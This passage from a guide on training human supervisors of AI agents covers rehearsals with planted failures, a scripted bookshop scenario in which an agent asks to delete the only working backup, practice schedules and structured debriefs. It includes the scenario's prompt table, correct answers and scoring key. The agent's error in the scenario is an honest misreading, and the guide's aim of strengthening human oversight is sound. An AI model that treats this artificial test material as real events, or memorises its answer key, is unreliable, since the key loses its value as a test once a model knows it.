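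Trainers shouldn't rely on their own sense of how obvious a failure is, because they already know the answer. Using the baseline results or testing the failure on a few colleagues is safer. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved some silent defects far more often than others.

### Surprises that turn out to be right

A supervisor who faces a disaster in every rehearsal may learn to stop anything that looks odd. The spacecraft experiments can't rule this out, because neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis.

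In an essay for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, a test pilot describes supervising the software that flies the US Air Force's experimental "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed planes meant to accompany fighter jets. His instinct was to stop the machine whenever it surprised him. In conventional software, an unexpected action usually means a malfunction, but with an agent he had to allow for behaviour that was "both correct and unexpected".

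A pilot gives the example of an aircraft patrolling an area when one corner is removed from it. A person would probably fly along the new boundary, but the agent may cut across to cover more ground. That could be a good solution or a dangerous one, and the pilot has to judge it on its merits. On the software's first live flight, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and he overrode it with a heading the team had planned beforehand. He worries that, without guidance, operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand. This is one pilot's experience rather than an experiment, but a course full of planted failures could easily teach operators to refuse unfamiliar actions too.

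He also advises sorting tasks by how hard they are for the agent rather than for a person. An agent trained to work in a rectangular area might adapt to a different mission more easily than to an area of another shape. Trainers can use this to make surprises realistic by choosing conditions in which the agent is likely to do something, right or wrong, that a person wouldn't.

Each scenario should therefore contain one or two actions that look alarming but are sound, and some runs should contain no failure. About one run in three could be a starting point, though none of these experiments compared different shares. The supervisors should know that such runs exist, because otherwise someone who has found nothing by the ninth prompt will refuse the tenth just in case.

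### The cloud-storage scenario

The following scenario is set in an invented online bookshop and covers the failure that scored 9 in the ranking. The agent's work is scripted, so every supervisor faces the same actions and gets the same answers to the same questions.

The agent's goal is to reduce the bookshop's storage bill by deleting files that nobody needs. The supervisor's written brief adds a rule that the company must always have at least one complete copy of the orders database less than a month old, besides the live database itself. The agent may delete a manual copy once a complete newer one exists. Without this rule, two competent people could disagree about the right answer.

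**The hidden problem.** Three weeks ago the bookshop moved its database to a new server. Before the move, an employee made a manual copy called "orders-snapshot". The nightly backup job has run on time ever since, but it has written only empty files, so the manual copy is now the only working backup.

**The approvals.** The agent asks for permission ten times.

| Prompt | What the agent asks to do | Right answer |
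|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete old sales reports that staff can generate again | Allow |
| 2 | Delete duplicate product photos, after comparing their contents | Allow |
| 3 | Move last year's server logs to cheaper storage | Allow |
| 4 | Create a 12 GB compressed copy of old newsletters | Allow |
| 5 | Delete the 90 GB of original newsletters, after testing the copy | Allow |
| 6 | Delete installers for software that nobody uses | Allow |
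| 7 | Permanently delete orders-snapshot (410 GB), "superseded by nightly backups" | Refuse |
| 8 | Delete 61,000 thumbnail images that the website recreates when needed | Allow |
| 9 | Delete test data from a trial website that closed in spring | Allow |
| 10 | Delete folders that contain no files | Allow |

Prompts 4 and 8 are the harmless surprises. Prompt 4 uses more space, although the job is to use less, and prompt 8 deletes far more files than any other. The log or the storage browser has to contain evidence that each sound action is sound, so that the supervisor can confirm it rather than guess.

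**The log.** Just before prompt 7, the log contains these entries:

- 14:02:10. Listed folder "nightly-backups": 21 files, newest from 02:00 today, total size 0 bytes.
- 14:02:12. Found newer backups. Marked "orders-snapshot" as superseded.
- 14:02:15. Asked permission to delete "orders-snapshot".

The cue is the size of the backup files, which the agent ignored when it counted them. The prompt doesn't mention the size, but the supervisor can find it in less than a minute by checking the log or opening the folder. If she asks the agent whether newer backups exist, it answers that there are 21, and if she asks how large they are, it answers correctly.

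The supervisor has 20 minutes for all ten prompts and must also answer five routine customer emails. That is enough time to investigate several prompts properly, but not all of them, and the emails compete for her attention as other work would. Before using the scenario, the trainer gives it to a colleague who knows cloud storage and hasn't seen the answer. If the colleague can't find the problem without a time limit, the cue is too well hidden. If the colleague finds it but can't finish in 20 minutes, the limit is too short.

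The right response is for the supervisor to refuse prompt 7, explain that the nightly backups are empty, report the broken backup job and allow the other nine prompts. If she only refused prompt 7, she would save the copy but leave the bookshop without new backups.

After the tenth prompt, the trainer makes the live database fail, whatever the supervisor decided. If she kept the copy, she can restore the orders placed until three weeks ago. If she allowed the deletion, she finds 21 empty files.

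Refusing prompt 7 counts as a catch, and refusing any of the nine sound actions counts as a false alarm. A question or a pause isn't a false alarm if she then allows the action. The trainer counts unanswered prompts separately, keeps the same records as in the baseline, and asks her at the end how large the nightly backups were. Her reasons for refusing and her answer about the backups help distinguish results that would otherwise look alike.

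| What happened at prompt 7 | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because the nightly backups were empty | Catch | She found and understood the evidence |
| Refused for another reason, such as the file's size | Catch | She may refuse large deletions in general, so prompt 8 is worth comparing |
| Allowed without opening the log or the folder | Miss | She trusted the description in the prompt |
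| Allowed after opening one of them, and can't recall the size | Miss | She looked without taking it in |
| Allowed, and recalls that the size was zero | Miss | She didn't see what it meant, or trusted the agent over the evidence |

One run contains only one planted failure, so the trainer has to pool the results of several scenarios before comparing anyone with their baseline.

The same material can be used for a sound run, in which each nightly file has its full 410 GB and everything else stays the same, including the wording of prompt 7. The supervisor should now allow the deletion, but one who has only learned never to delete a backup will refuse it. In a harder version, the nightly files are the right size but corrupt, so she has to try restoring one. To give her practice in watching the log, the trainer can remove prompt 7 and let the agent start the deletion without asking, with a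 two-minute delay during which she can cancel it. The trainer should change the names, the order of the prompts and the position of the failure each time, or people will remember the answer instead of checking.

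## Running many short rehearsals

The bookshop scenario takes 20 minutes and contains one planted failure. A supervisor needs many such runs to see everything she relies on go wrong, so each has to be short. Half an hour, including the review afterwards, is a sensible limit for an ordinary session. Bainbridge cited about the same limit for watching a quiet display.

A run of ten prompts can't prepare a supervisor for how her checking may slacken over a longer session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts stopped fewer dangerous commands than those near the start. An occasional long run, in which the agent works correctly for an hour before the failure, would let the supervisor see how much her checking slackens. But if every run were that long, she would see only a handful of failures a year.

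The early hours of practice also tend to bring the largest gains. The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes a Navy course in bombing ground targets. The pilots' average error halved in the first four hours of flying and fell to less than a third of its starting level after 14 hours. Among qualified pilots, a 20% difference in flying time made only a 4% difference to their landings on aircraft carriers. The board proposes moving people on to a harder task once their improvement levels off.

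### Stopping at the mistake

In most simulation training, people play a scenario to the end and then discuss it. In rapid-cycle deliberate practice, the instructor stops the trainee at a mistake, explains the correct action, and has the trainee try again immediately from a few steps earlier. When the trainee gets it right, the instructor moves on to something harder.

Hunt and colleagues introduced the method in *Pediatric resident resuscitation skills improve after "rapid cycle deliberate practice" training* (2014). They taught pediatric residents what to do in the first five minutes after a patient collapses. Earlier research had found that residents barely improved at this during residency. The residents did better after the course, but Hunt's team didn't randomly assign them to different kinds of training, so the study can't show whether rapid cycles work better than the same time spent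 on full scenarios.

Later research has only partly settled this. *Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice in Healthcare Simulation* (Ng, Primiani and Orchanian-Cheff, 2021) reviewed 23 studies and found good results immediately after training, but left unclear whether the method was better than ordinary simulation. *Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice Compared With Traditional Simulation Debriefing for Resuscitation Skills* (Flood, Mittga and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, notes in its introduction that evidence of better retention was still lacking.

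*Rapid-cycle deliberate practice versus after-event debriefing clinical simulation in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (De Castro, Coriolano and colleagues, 2022) reports a small trial that randomly assigned groups of emergency doctors to rapid cycles or to a debrief at the end, then compared nine teams on a simulated cardiac arrest. The five rapid-cycle teams typically gave the first electric shock after about 10 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for the other four. They also kept up chest compressions for 80% of the time, compared with 64%. They recognised the arrest and named the heart rhythm a few seconds sooner, but those differences could be due to chance.

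Nine teams are too few to rule out an improvement in recognition. Still, the clear gains were in carrying out known steps quickly, whereas a supervisor's main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. Stopping at the mistake could get in the way of learning to notice, because if the trainer interrupts whenever the supervisor approves a bad action, she soon learns that silence means she was right.

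Rapid cycles suit the mechanical parts of the job, such as pausing the agent, listing the files behind an approval prompt or restoring a backup. When the supervisor is learning to notice problems, the trainer should let the run finish. If she approved deleting the only backup, she and the trainer can return to that prompt after the debrief so that she can practise checking the size of the newer files. She then gets a variation on the problem, since repeating the same prompt would only test her memory of the answer.

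### How quickly skill fades

Within 45 days of leaving the course, the bombing pilots were no more accurate than before it, according to an analysis of 241 bombing runs that the Defense Science Board cites. Nobody measured their accuracy in between, so the improvement may have disappeared in three weeks or in six.

Other skills last longer. In *Development and evaluation of a learning intervention targeting first-year resident defibrillation skills*, 23 junior doctors in pediatrics could still use a defibrillator competently four months after a short course of deliberate practice. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the doctors may have used the skill in the meantime. Defibrillation is also much simpler than bombing and has a fixed order of steps.

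Experience with autopilots suggests that a supervisor's thinking skills are most at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner et al. (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

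A supervisor is similarly unlikely to forget where the pause button is, but she may well lose the habit of working out for herself whether an action makes sense. Refresher sessions should therefore focus mostly on judging the agent's work. For the same reason, training that helps drivers take over from automated cars more quickly wouldn't necessarily help her. A driver may have seconds to regain control of the steering, while someone reviewing a deletion often has minutes but has to understand what she is looking at.

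In memory research, people generally remember more from several separate sessions than from the same amount of study in one sitting, though much of the evidence concerns facts and word lists rather than judgements about somebody else's work. Short sessions also help because testing people refreshes the skill being tested, an effect the Defense Science Board mentions as a nuisance for researchers. The board found that people can regain complex skills within a few weeks even after years without practice, so a supervisor returning from long leave probably needs a few extra rehearsals rather than the whole course again.

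### Realism and the Navy's fighter school

A rehearsal needs to reproduce whatever makes the real task difficult. The US military learned this in combat with its Sparrow missile. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) recounts that in tests before the Vietnam War, crews fired well-maintained missiles at high-flying drones that didn't try to escape. The results suggested that the missile would hit 71% of the time, but in the first four years of air combat over North Vietnam, fewer than 9% of shots brought down an aircraft. A supervisor who practises only on obvious failures could likewise get a misleadingly high score.

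Other kinds of realism matter less. The Defense Science Board saw a networked flight simulator that was visibly imperfect but could still be used to practise 80 to 85% of the complex air-combat tasks taught at a full training centre. In a supervisor's rehearsal, the prompts and logs have to match the real ones because she will find the evidence there, but the invented company's logo doesn't have to look real.

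The best-known argument for realistic practice comes from the US Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Topgun. In the spring of 1968, Navy fighters were doing badly against North Vietnamese MiGs, and the head of the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why and suggest fixes that would triple their performance. Ault's report was largely about missiles, but Angevine notes that Ault attributed many of the problems with them to poorly trained crews and called for a school. The Navy opened one late that year, and more than 200 airmen had gone through it by mid-1972.

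The instructors flew aircraft similar to MiGs and copied the enemy's tactics. James Albright, a former US Air Force pilot, quotes the psychologist Anders Ericsson's account of how the course worked. Students fought the instructors with cameras instead of weapons and usually lost badly at first. After each day's flights they reviewed the recordings on the ground, and they flew again the next day.

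Angevine compares air combat before and after the school opened.

| | Before the school | After the school |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 MiGs shot down, 6 aircraft lost (October 1967 to October 1968) | 24 shot down, 2 lost (January 1972 to January 1973) |
| Air Force | 27 shot down, 24 lost (October 1967 to March 1968) | 48 shot down, 24 lost (January 1972 to January 1973) |

The Navy's ratio of victories to losses rose from 1.5 to 12, though the later figure covers only its F-4 fighters. The ratio for the Air Force, which didn't reform its training in time, rose from about 1.1 to 2. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) reports that the defence analyst Barry Watts considers the comparison between the Navy's two periods as close to a controlled experiment as real combat allows.

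That is too generous, and even the size of the improvement is uncertain. Angevine's figures imply an eightfold improvement. The article reporting Watts's view puts it at twenty-four times, which implies that the Navy had earlier lost two aircraft for every MiG it shot down. Albright's starting point is nine victories to ten losses in the first half of 1968.

The sample is also small. If every fight had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as Angevine's about one time in 30. But the fights weren't independent, and eight of the 24 later victories came on a single day, 10 May 1972. Without that day, chance would produce such a gap closer to one time in ten. Excluding the Navy's best day is a harsh test, but it shows how heavily the result depends on that day.

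William Sayers, a former US military analyst writing for HistoryNet, offers rival explanations. He points out that ships with radar warned Navy pilots of approaching MiGs, while Air Force pilots further inland often had no warning. After the Air Force set up its own warning centre in August 1972, its fighters on patrol shot down 15 MiGs for one loss, although it had no comparable school. Sayers also notes that seven of the eight MiGs shot down on 10 May were MiG-17s, an older type that North Vietnam then largely withdrew.

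Better radar explains the gap between the two services better than it explains the Navy's own improvement, because the Navy's ships had received it in early 1967, before the Navy's bad year. Differences in aircraft don't explain much either, since both services relied mainly on versions of the F-4. The effect of the missiles is harder to separate from that of training. According to Angevine, a new Navy version of the Sidewinder missile scored with 23 of 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version scored with four of 31. But the school also taught crews to choose the Sidewinder over the unreliable Sparrow, so some of that advantage came from training.

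The Navy had also kept experienced crews in the war, while the Air Force's rotation policy brought in newer ones. Angevine still considers training the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war agreed, and they had little reason to flatter the Navy. The record supports the view that the Navy's changes worked together and that training was probably an important part of them, but it doesn't show how much training achieved by itself.

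Research showed that pilots were most likely to be shot down in their first ten missions, so in 1975 the Air Force created the Red Flag exercises to give them the equivalent of those missions in practice. In CSBA's *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (2008), Watts describes the same reasoning behind the wider move to realistic combat training. Supervisors seem to face a similar risk the first time they meet each kind of failure, as the spacecraft experiments suggested. But fighter pilots on such a course practised every day, which is far more practice than an hour a month.

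### Adding time pressure

Time pressure belongs in later rehearsals. The Defense Science Board describes military training as a series of layers, in which people learn single skills, then combine them, and only then practise at night, in bad weather or when tired. It warns against expecting realistic combat exercises to work well for units that haven't learned the basics.

A supervisor can start with no deadline and no other tasks. Once she reliably finds failures, the trainer adds a time limit, then emails or a second agent to supervise. If her catch rate then drops sharply, she probably knows what to check but can't decide what to check first. The next few runs should give her practice at setting priorities, for example by mixing one irreversible deletion with several actions she could easily undo.

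### Failures the supervisor doesn't expect

Airline pilots have to practise certain emergencies at regular intervals, and they usually know which one is coming. A 2013 experiment by Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), tested how much this practice helps. They gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies in a simulator, sometimes in the way the pilots had practised them and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when an emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came as a surprise.

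The pilots had often practised the response but had little practice in recognising when they needed it. A course in which every third prompt is a bad deletion could leave a supervisor with the same weakness. She would learn to refuse bad deletions when told to expect them, but might not learn to notice one without a warning.

Unpredictable practice seems to help pilots handle surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, taught 20 pilots to deal with control problems in an aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten practised in a fixed, predictable way, and the other ten practised with varied, unpredictable versions of the problems. In a surprise test, the varied group understood and handled the problem better. The two groups performed about equally in the control tests, which makes it less likely that the varied group simply contained better pilots.

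During practice, however, the varied group took longer to identify the failures. A trainer who judged the courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have picked the wrong one. The experiment was small, and it tested the pilots soon after training, so it can't show how long the advantage lasts.

In a rehearsal, the supervisor knows that a failure may come, but the trainer can still vary which function it affects and when. The trainer also needs to vary the order of failures, because people may be unusually alert just after a visible one. If every silent failure followed a crash, the supervisor could take each crash as a warning.

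The National Academies list as an open question when teams of people and AI need varied experience and when they need standardised practice. They note that standard procedures are common in stressful work where departing from them can do serious harm. For supervisors, a reasonable compromise is to keep the steps for stopping the agent the same in every rehearsal and vary everything that leads up to them.

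### A schedule for one hour a month

If an employer allows each supervisor one hour of rehearsal a month, that makes 12 hours a year, less than the 14 flying hours of the bombing course. Splitting each hour into two half-hour sessions would shorten the gap between sessions from a month to about two weeks, well under the 45 days in which the bombing pilots lost everything they had gained.

The first two months should cover every function the supervisor relies on. There are five for the cloud-storage agent. Each of the four sessions has two six-minute runs, each followed by a five-minute review and another try at anything she missed. The remaining eight minutes are for briefing her and practising the controls in rapid cycles. Five of the eight runs contain a failure, one for each function, and the other three contain none.

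From the third month, each session has one longer run:

- 3 minutes to explain the agent's task and permissions
- 12 minutes of supervision, with about six actions to judge and some other work to do
- 10 minutes for the debrief
- 5 minutes to try a variation on whatever she found hardest

Of the 20 sessions left in the year, 13 contain a planted failure, so each function fails at least twice more, in a different form each time. Over the whole year, the supervisor goes through 28 runs, 18 of them with a failure.

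| Choice | What supports it | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A session every two weeks | Bombing skill had gone within 45 days, and spreading practice out generally helps memory | Two weeks rather than one or three |
| Every function fails early | In the spacecraft experiments, wariness of one function didn't carry over to another | Doing it in two months |
| Varied failures at unpredictable times | Small simulator experiments with airline pilots | How much to vary them |
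| Rapid cycles for the controls | Better immediate performance in resuscitation training | Using them for software, and for how long |
| About a third of runs without a failure | No direct evidence | The whole number |
| A 12-minute run with six actions | No direct evidence | Both numbers, chosen to fit half an hour |
| Other work and a time limit from the third month | The military habit of teaching basic skills first | The starting date |

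None of the evidence in the middle column comes from people supervising AI agents, so the employer should treat the schedule as a starting point. If two sessions a month are impractical, one hour-long session a month would still keep the gap between sessions under 45 days, provided nobody skips a month. Saving the time for a two-day course each year would be a mistake, because people could lose much of what they learned long before the next one.

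The schedule also has to follow changes in the agent. The National Academies warn that trainers will need to reassess their material continually because AI systems keep changing. If an update lets the agent delete files without approval, the next session should use the new settings, even if that means postponing the simulated failure planned for that week.

The trainer can avoid the work of writing 28 separate scenarios by using several versions of each one. The bookshop scenario already has three, and ten scenarios like it would be enough for a year, as long as the trainer leaves a few months between versions of the same story.

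## Holding a structured debrief after each rehearsal

A supervisor who finds 21 empty files where the backups should be knows that she made a mistake, but may not know why. In the debrief, she and the trainer work out the cause and what she will do differently. The schedule allows ten minutes for this in a longer session and five after each short run.

### The seven steps

In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) asked six questions of students who had just tried to escape from a simulated fire: what they had intended, what had happened, which actions had helped, which had got in the way, what they intended next time and how they would achieve it. A debrief for supervisors can use similar questions, with more attention to what the person saw. The minutes below are for a longer session.

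1. Restate the aim. The supervisor says what the agent was supposed to achieve and what it had to leave alone. (1 minute)
2. Rebuild the timeline from the record, including what she opened and when. (2 minutes)
3. Find the last moment at which she could still have changed the outcome. (1 minute)
4. Ask what she saw at that moment and what she expected to happen. (2 minutes)
5. Find the cause, checking her explanation against the record. (2 minutes)
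6. Agree one change, worded so that an observer could tell whether she had made it. (1 minute)
7. Decide how the next rehearsal will test that change. (1 minute)

The trainer should ask the supervisor what she remembers before showing her the record, because seeing the record will change her memory. Otherwise the trainer might never learn that she had misremembered a reading, as some students did in the spacecraft experiments. In the bookshop scenario, the trainer writes down her answer about the size of the nightly backups before the debrief starts.

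Limiting the supervisor to one change is a matter of judgement. One change is easier to remember than three, and the trainer can see whether it worked.

Once the cause is clear, the debrief should turn to what needs to change. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announces the Army's current guidance on such reviews, lists immediate retraining and revised procedures among the actions that can follow. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, advice for hospital teams from a US health agency, also includes a method for formally changing the plan.

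### Who leads, and what they need

The trainer leads the debrief and should know the supervisor's work well enough to judge her explanation, but the supervisor should do most of the explaining. At the US Army's National Training Center, where units fight a simulated war, staff at first critiqued each unit, but according to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, this didn't produce the results they wanted. Under the Army's current guidance, the facilitator summarises what happened and then helps the soldiers discover for themselves how to do better.

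Software may be able to lead some debriefs. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, people practised newborn resuscitation in an on-screen simulation, and some then had a debrief run by a computer. The debriefed group scored better on non-technical skills, such as decision-making, in the first session after the baseline. They were still ahead in the second, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial compared the computer debrief with no debrief, so it can't show whether a person would have led a better one.

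The record of the rehearsal should include the agent's log, every approval prompt with the time and the supervisor's answer, and a screen recording or a list of what she opened. The log alone shows what the agent did, but not whether she looked at it. After the debrief, the trainer needs to keep only a line or two on the cause, the agreed change and the planned test.

### A debrief of the bookshop scenario

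Suppose a supervisor approved prompt 7, in which the agent asked to delete the bookshop's only working backup. She begins the debrief by restating the aim, which was to cut the storage bill while keeping a complete backup of the orders database less than a month old. The trainer then shows her the record.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The agent lists the nightly backups: 21 files, newest from 02:00 today, total size 0 bytes |
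| 14:02:15 | It asks permission to delete "orders-snapshot" |
| 14:02:40 | She opens the folder of nightly backups |
| 14:02:52 | She closes the folder and starts answering a customer's email |
| 14:03:30 | She approves the deletion |
| 14:03:31 | The agent permanently deletes the file |
| 14:11:00 | The live database fails, and she finds that the nightly backups are empty |

The last chance to change the outcome was at 14:03:30. She best remembers the database failure at 14:11, but by then she could do nothing about the missing copy.

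Before the debrief, she had guessed that the nightly backups came to about 400 GB. She now explains that she opened the folder to look for a recent file, because the brief said "less than a month old". The newest file was from that morning, so she expected the deletion to be harmless.

She first blames the emails, but the record shows that she closed the folder before opening the email. When the trainer asks what else she would have checked with five more minutes, she says she would have checked nothing, because she thought she had finished. The trainer then goes back to prompt 5, where she approved deleting the original newsletters after reading in the log that the agent had tested the compressed copy. At prompt 7 the log had no record of a test, and she didn't notice. The most likely cause is that she took a recent file as proof of a working backup, so she checked how old the copy was but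 not whether it was complete.

One student in the fire simulator concluded, "Be more careful, don't be so reckless". That conclusion is useless because it doesn't tell anyone what to look at, and nobody could check later whether the student had followed it. Another student resolved to put out only the necessary fires, and an observer could at least see whether the student did that.

She and the trainer agree that before approving the permanent deletion of anything the company can't recreate, she will find the remaining copy and check its size. This rule is usable because it specifies when to act and what to do, and the record will show whether she did it. It has to cover the copy's contents as well as its existence, because she had already found 21 files that looked like a second copy. It is limited to what the company can't recreate because eight of the ten prompts are requests to delete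 something, and the bookshop could easily recreate most of it.

In the last five minutes of the session, the supervisor practices checking the backup before she allows a deletion, using a folder of contracts whose backup turns out to be empty. Two weeks later, a different scenario includes one deletion with a sound backup and one whose backup holds only a tenth of the data. If she checks both backups, allows the first deletion and refuses the second, the change has worked. If she refuses both, she has only become reluctant to delete things. The trainer can also test the habit in a run without a failure, since the record shows whether she looked at the backup. Including such runs keeps her from expecting the same failure in every session.

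The trainer should also report that the approval prompt didn't show the size of the nightly backups, because adding it might help every supervisor.

Successful runs need a debrief too, though a shorter one, because a supervisor can refuse the right action for the wrong reason.

### What the research found

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, provide the main evidence that debriefs work. The earlier one, published in 2013 and cited by Muñoz and colleagues, pooled 46 samples from 31 studies. To be included, a debrief had to deal with a specific event, involve people actively, aim at improvement rather than judgement, and use at least one source of information besides the person's own memory. The analysis excluded sessions in which a coach simply told someone how to improve.

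The average benefit was a d of 0.67, meaning that average scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. (This d is not the same as the d′ used in the baseline.) If supervisors without debriefs caught 60% of planted failures on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a benefit of this size would raise the average by 10 points, to 70%.

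The paper also describes this result as a 25% improvement, meaning a gain of 25 percentile points. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 would lift an average person from the 50th to the 75th percentile of people without a debrief. The same conversion gives the paper's other percentages. The figure is easy to misread as 25% better performance, which in the example would be a catch rate of 75%. Without three unusually large results, d falls to 0.54, or about 21 percentile points, so the often-quoted gain of 20 to 25% is a gain in percentile rank.

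*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a d of 0.79, which would put the average person at about the 79th percentile. But it measured different outcomes from the 2013 analysis. According to *After-Action Reviews*, QIC-WD's summary for the child welfare field, the 2021 outcomes included satisfaction, confidence, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance. The 2013 analysis covered only performance, although some of its studies relied on ratings, including self-ratings.

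In the 2013 analysis, studies that used objective measures had an average d of 0.58, compared with 1.07 for studies that used ratings. The 0.58 figure is the most relevant for supervisors because a catch rate is an objective measure.

Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because in 29 of the 46 samples researchers compared the same people or teams before and after the debrief. The other 17 used a separate group without a debrief and found a similar benefit (0.72, compared with 0.63), which is reassuring, but a separate group helps only if it gets the same practice. Muñoz and colleagues describe a 2005 study of resuscitation training in which the comparison group hadn't used the simulator at all before the test, so its results don't show how much the debriefs added.

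### What makes a debrief work better

The 2013 analysis compared several kinds of debrief. The number of samples is in brackets.

| Kind of debrief | Average d | Average d without the three largest results |
|---|---|---|
| Team debrief, measured by team performance | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Team debrief, measured by individual performance | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
| Individual debrief about the person's own performance | 0.71 (19) | 0.56 (18) |
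| Individual debrief about the team's performance | 0.39 (2) | 0.39 (2) |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| Highly structured | 0.69 (13) | 0.56 (11) |
| Moderately structured | 0.54 (18) | 0.54 (18) |
| Unstructured | 0.32 (1) | 0.32 (1) |
| With video or other media | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without such media | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |

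Many of the differences shrink when the three largest results are removed. Matching the debrief to the team looks very valuable in the middle column (1.20 compared with 0.41), but much less so in the last column. Without those three results, highly structured debriefs are hardly better than moderately structured ones. A facilitator still seems to help a good deal, but only two samples had no facilitator.

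Keiser and Arthur examined similar features across more studies. In QIC-WD's account, objective records such as videos made debriefs more effective overall. Teams reviewing their teamwork did better when they led the debrief themselves, while individuals reviewing their own work did better with an expert in the subject. The objective record mattered less when individuals had that expert. QIC-WD also concludes that the amount of structure doesn't matter, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 figures as reported, but not if the largest results are left out.

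A supervisor who works alone should review her decisions with someone who knows the work. If two people share the job, one reading the log while the other answers prompts, they should also review how they passed information to each other. The seven steps mainly help keep a ten-minute conversation on track, and a trainer needn't follow them word for word.

It isn't clear how long a debrief should be. The average in the 2013 analysis was about 18 minutes, with no sign that longer ones worked better. QIC-WD reports that debriefs of more than 20 minutes were more effective for individuals than for teams, while AHRQ suggests that hospital teams may need three minutes or less. The ten minutes in the schedule are a compromise. A trainer who regularly runs out of time before step 6 should drop the second attempt at the task and keep the agreed change.

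The kind of task may matter as well. Gonzalez (2023), in *Rapid Response After-Action Review*, reports that a follow-up by Keiser and Arthur (2022), *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, concluded that debriefs worked better after complex tasks. This is encouraging for supervisors, because judging an agent's work is often complex. But complex tasks don't always involve failures that are rare or hard to notice, so the finding may not apply to those failures.

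Technology could do more in a debrief than play back a recording. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, by Keiser, covers 113 debriefs from 91 studies. Technology was part of the task in 92% of them and helped provide feedback in 52%, but there was little guidance on how best to use it. In supervisor debriefs, software could line up the agent's log with the screen recording, which would save the trainer most of the work in step 2.

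### How far the evidence carries over

Of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis, 40 came from simulations, so its results are relevant to rehearsals, which are also simulations. But the analysis didn't separate tasks in which people had to notice a rare problem from tasks in which the problem was obvious, as in resuscitation training, where everyone knows that the patient is in trouble. A debrief might help supervisors more when a problem is hard to notice, because they can see exactly what they overlooked, or it might help them less, because the next failure will look different.

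In the fire-simulator experiment, debriefs brought no measurable benefit, either during training or afterwards. Muñoz and colleagues randomly assigned students either to a ten-minute debrief after each of four practice sessions or to reading literature instead, and 84 of them returned about 12 weeks later for a new scenario. Before any debrief, the debrief group happened to score 179 points more than the reading group. Its lead was 114 points by the end of training and 30 points when the students returned.

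After the last practice session, the students who had debriefs nevertheless rated their own learning higher than the other students did, at 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.5. An employer who judged debriefs by supervisors' ratings of their own learning would have considered these a success.

Several things could explain the result. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but not a small one. After each session, the comparison group answered a short questionnaire about what they had learned, which may have worked as a brief debrief. The facilitators were research assistants who made sure the students answered every question on time, whereas an expert in fire safety might have challenged an answer like "be more careful". The students' scores also improved considerably with practice alone, so the debriefs may have had less to add.

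Muñoz and colleagues found only one earlier study that had isolated the long-term effect of debriefs. In it, anaesthetists who had one debrief scored 3.5% higher six to nine months later, while a comparison group didn't improve.

Published studies may also make debriefs look better than they are, because journals tend to favour positive results. Only two of the 31 studies in the 2013 analysis were unpublished. The researchers found no clear sign of bias and calculated that it would take 108 missing samples with no effect to bring d below 0.2, but only 16 to bring it below 0.5. An evidence summary from the Australian Catholic University describes the checks for such bias in Keiser and Arthur's 2021 analysis as mixed and rates the quality of that analysis as fairly low. Cradick's unpublished master's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review* (2014), found that debriefs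 didn't improve the performance of student discussion groups.

The benefit also varied from study to study. With the three largest results excluded, the 2013 analysis still estimated that the true effect would lie between 0.35 and 0.73 in about 80% of settings. A trainer should expect a moderate benefit and measure it, rather than assume it will match the average.

Staff may skip debriefs even when they are mandatory. Gonzalez introduced mandatory debriefs on one ward of a US military hospital after emergencies in which a patient suddenly got worse. She trained the staff and gave them a standard electronic form, but they held only 17 debriefs after 35 emergencies. Reports of safety problems during such emergencies fell from four a month to one by the end of the project, but the debriefs can hardly explain the fall, because those figures cover all the hospital's ordinary adult wards. In a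 rehearsal, the trainer can keep the debrief from being skipped by making it part of the session and shortening the simulation if time is tight.

Muñoz and colleagues suspect that people forget the lessons of a debrief unless they have to recall them. They suggest having people summarise the lessons at the end of each session and recall them over the following weeks. A week after the session, the trainer could send each supervisor a one-line question, such as "What do you check before approving a permanent deletion?" The supervisor should answer from memory before looking at her notes.

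## Getting honest self-critique from supervisors

In the bookshop debrief, the supervisor first blamed the customer emails, though the record showed that she had closed the backup folder before opening any of them. She may have been making an excuse, or she may have believed it. People who hide their mistakes need to know that admitting one won't hurt them, but that reassurance isn't enough for people who don't know they made a mistake, because they need to see the evidence.

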